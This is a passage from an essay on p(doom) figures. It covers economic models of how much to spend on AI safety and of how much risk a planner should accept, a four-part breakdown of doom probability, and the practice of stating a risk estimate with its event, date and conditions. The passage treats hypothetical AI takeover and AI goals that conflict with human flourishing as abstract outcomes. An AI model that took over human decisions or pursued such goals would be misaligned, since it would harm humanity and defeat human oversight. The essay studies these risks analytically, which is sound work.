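With these values, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year, even with no weight on future generations. If $\delta_0$ is 0.5%, the figure falls to 8.3%, and if $\delta_0$ is 0.1%, the best choice is to spend nothing. The share of the risk that spending can remove matters as much as the baseline risk. If spending can remove only 20% of the risk instead of 50%, the best choice is to spend 5.9%. Jones ran 10 million simulations that varied all these inputs at random over wide ranges. The best choice averaged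 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations.

None of the quantities in the table is an unconditional p(doom). $\delta_0$ is the risk if nobody spends anything, and $\varphi$ and $\xi$ describe the effect of spending. An unconditional estimate would average $\delta(x)$ over the amounts that people might actually spend. For example, a forecaster who expects people to follow Jones's plan would report a p(doom) of 0.67%. If an economist mistakenly uses that as $\delta_0$, the recommended spending falls from 15.8% of GDP to about 11.5%, because the 0.67% already includes the benefit of the spending.

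The error is small if the forecaster expects almost no spending. But Paul Christiano thought an AI takeover would be more than three times as likely if no one tried to prevent it as with the efforts he expected, so the choice of baseline can matter a lot.

Even so, a rough baseline is enough to distinguish between very different levels of spending. The tournament's median forecasts of extinction from AI by 2050 were 0.03% for superforecasters and 1.1% for experts. In the version of Jones's model in which the danger arrives after 20 years, the first figure leads to no spending and the second to about 11% of GDP a year. These results are approximate because the model needs the risk with no spending and the forecasts are unconditional, but only a very large correction would close the gap.

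Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, split the total into four probabilities. The first, $p_1$, is the chance that transformative AI arrives within a given period, which they define as AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. If it does, $p_2$ is the chance that it takes over the main decisions. If it takes over, $p_3$ is the chance that its goals conflict with human flourishing. If its goals are good at first, $p_4$ is the chance that it can't correct them when circumstances change, which eventually proves fatal. Then

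$$p(\text{doom}) = p_1p_2p_3 + p_1p_2(1-p_3)\,p_4$$

They chose sets of values to match well-known people's totals, and warn readers not to attribute the values to those people. Three of the sets give totals between 15% and 20%. The table shows what else they imply:

| $p_1, p_2, p_3, p_4$ | No transformative AI | AI arrives but doesn't take over | AI takes over and people flourish | Doom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
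| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 6% | 19% |
| 1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.5 | 0% | 70% | 11% | 20% |
| 1, 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0% | 20% | 65% | 15% |

The people in these rows would give nearly the same number but expect very different futures. Someone in the second row hopes people will stay in charge, while someone in the third hopes a good AI will replace them.

Growiec and Prettner then ask how much risk a planner acting for all of humanity should accept for very fast economic growth. If transformative AI raises growth to 30% a year and the planner discounts the future at 3% a year, the answer depends mostly on *risk aversion*, which measures how quickly extra wealth loses its value. At a risk aversion of 1, the planner accepts up to a 45% chance of immediate extinction. At 1.5, the value they consider realistic, the limit is 0.28%, and at 2 it's about 0.001%. So a planner with a risk aversion of 1.5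 should refuse whether the risk is 1% or 90%, and needs to know only whether it is above 0.28%.

The limit applies to the risk if AI takes over, not to p(doom). In the first row of the table, p(doom) is 19%, but three-quarters of takeovers end in doom. A planner who compared the limit with p(doom) would be using a figure that includes futures in which nobody builds the technology.

Growiec and Prettner also estimate that, even at a risk aversion of 1, people would give up 87.5% of their consumption every year to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. But they compare a risky future with a perfectly safe one, so their estimate is an upper limit that applies only if the payment removes all the danger. A government would still need something like Jones's $\varphi$ and $\xi$ to decide how much to spend.

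The two models cover different events. Growiec and Prettner leave out people who misuse AI, whereas Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, reports that one of Jones's two worst cases is an AI-designed virus in the wrong hands. An economist who borrows someone's p(doom) for either model has to check whether the estimate includes misuse.

### A total with its event, date and conditions

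People who want to keep the number can answer many of these objections by adding a sentence or two. Speaker A could say, "I think there's a 45% chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. I think there's a 30% chance that the major powers sign a strict agreement, and the risk is 10% if they do and 60% if they don't." Someone deciding how much to save can use the 45%, a diplomat can use the gap between 10% and 60%, and anyone can check the arithmetic.

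A commenter on the 2026 essay considered this the obvious solution, since people can explain what they mean in real conversations. The commenter gives the chance that everyone dies within a generation after superintelligence arrives, and adds that other bad outcomes are also likely. *My AI Opinions*, a post on Astral Codex Ten written after somebody misinterpreted the blogger's views, does something similar for the arrival of AGI. It defines AGI as AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives a 25% chance that it arrives by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045.

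*My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's why* goes further and tries to state every assumption. The writer, who had just debated Shapira in front of an audience, didn't claim to have found the right answer and invited people who disagreed to publish their own explanations in the same style. The decimal places suggest more precision than anyone could have, but a reader who objects to the total can look for the assumption that produced it.

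People can easily drop the conditions when they repeat someone else's figure, as they did with the deadline in Hubinger's estimate. A speaker who expects this should keep the statement short and include only the condition that changes the figure most.

*In partial defence of p(doom)* explains its 20% chance of survival in two sentences. Most of it comes from the possibility that the US government ensures nobody in the world builds superintelligence before people know how to do it safely, and a little comes from the possibility of being completely wrong. If these account for 16 and 4 percentage points, the risk without that government action would be 80/84, or about 95%.

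One reader noticed that this left almost no room for AI research to stall. The reader put the chance of a stall at 10–20% or more, and thought it might give safety researchers time to catch up. AGI might cost more to run than human workers, the reader suggested, and AI might not learn from a few examples as people do. The writer replied that running costs keep falling, and that training can produce abilities that nobody understands well enough to program. If the writer had given only the 80%, the reader couldn't have known that a stall was missing from it.
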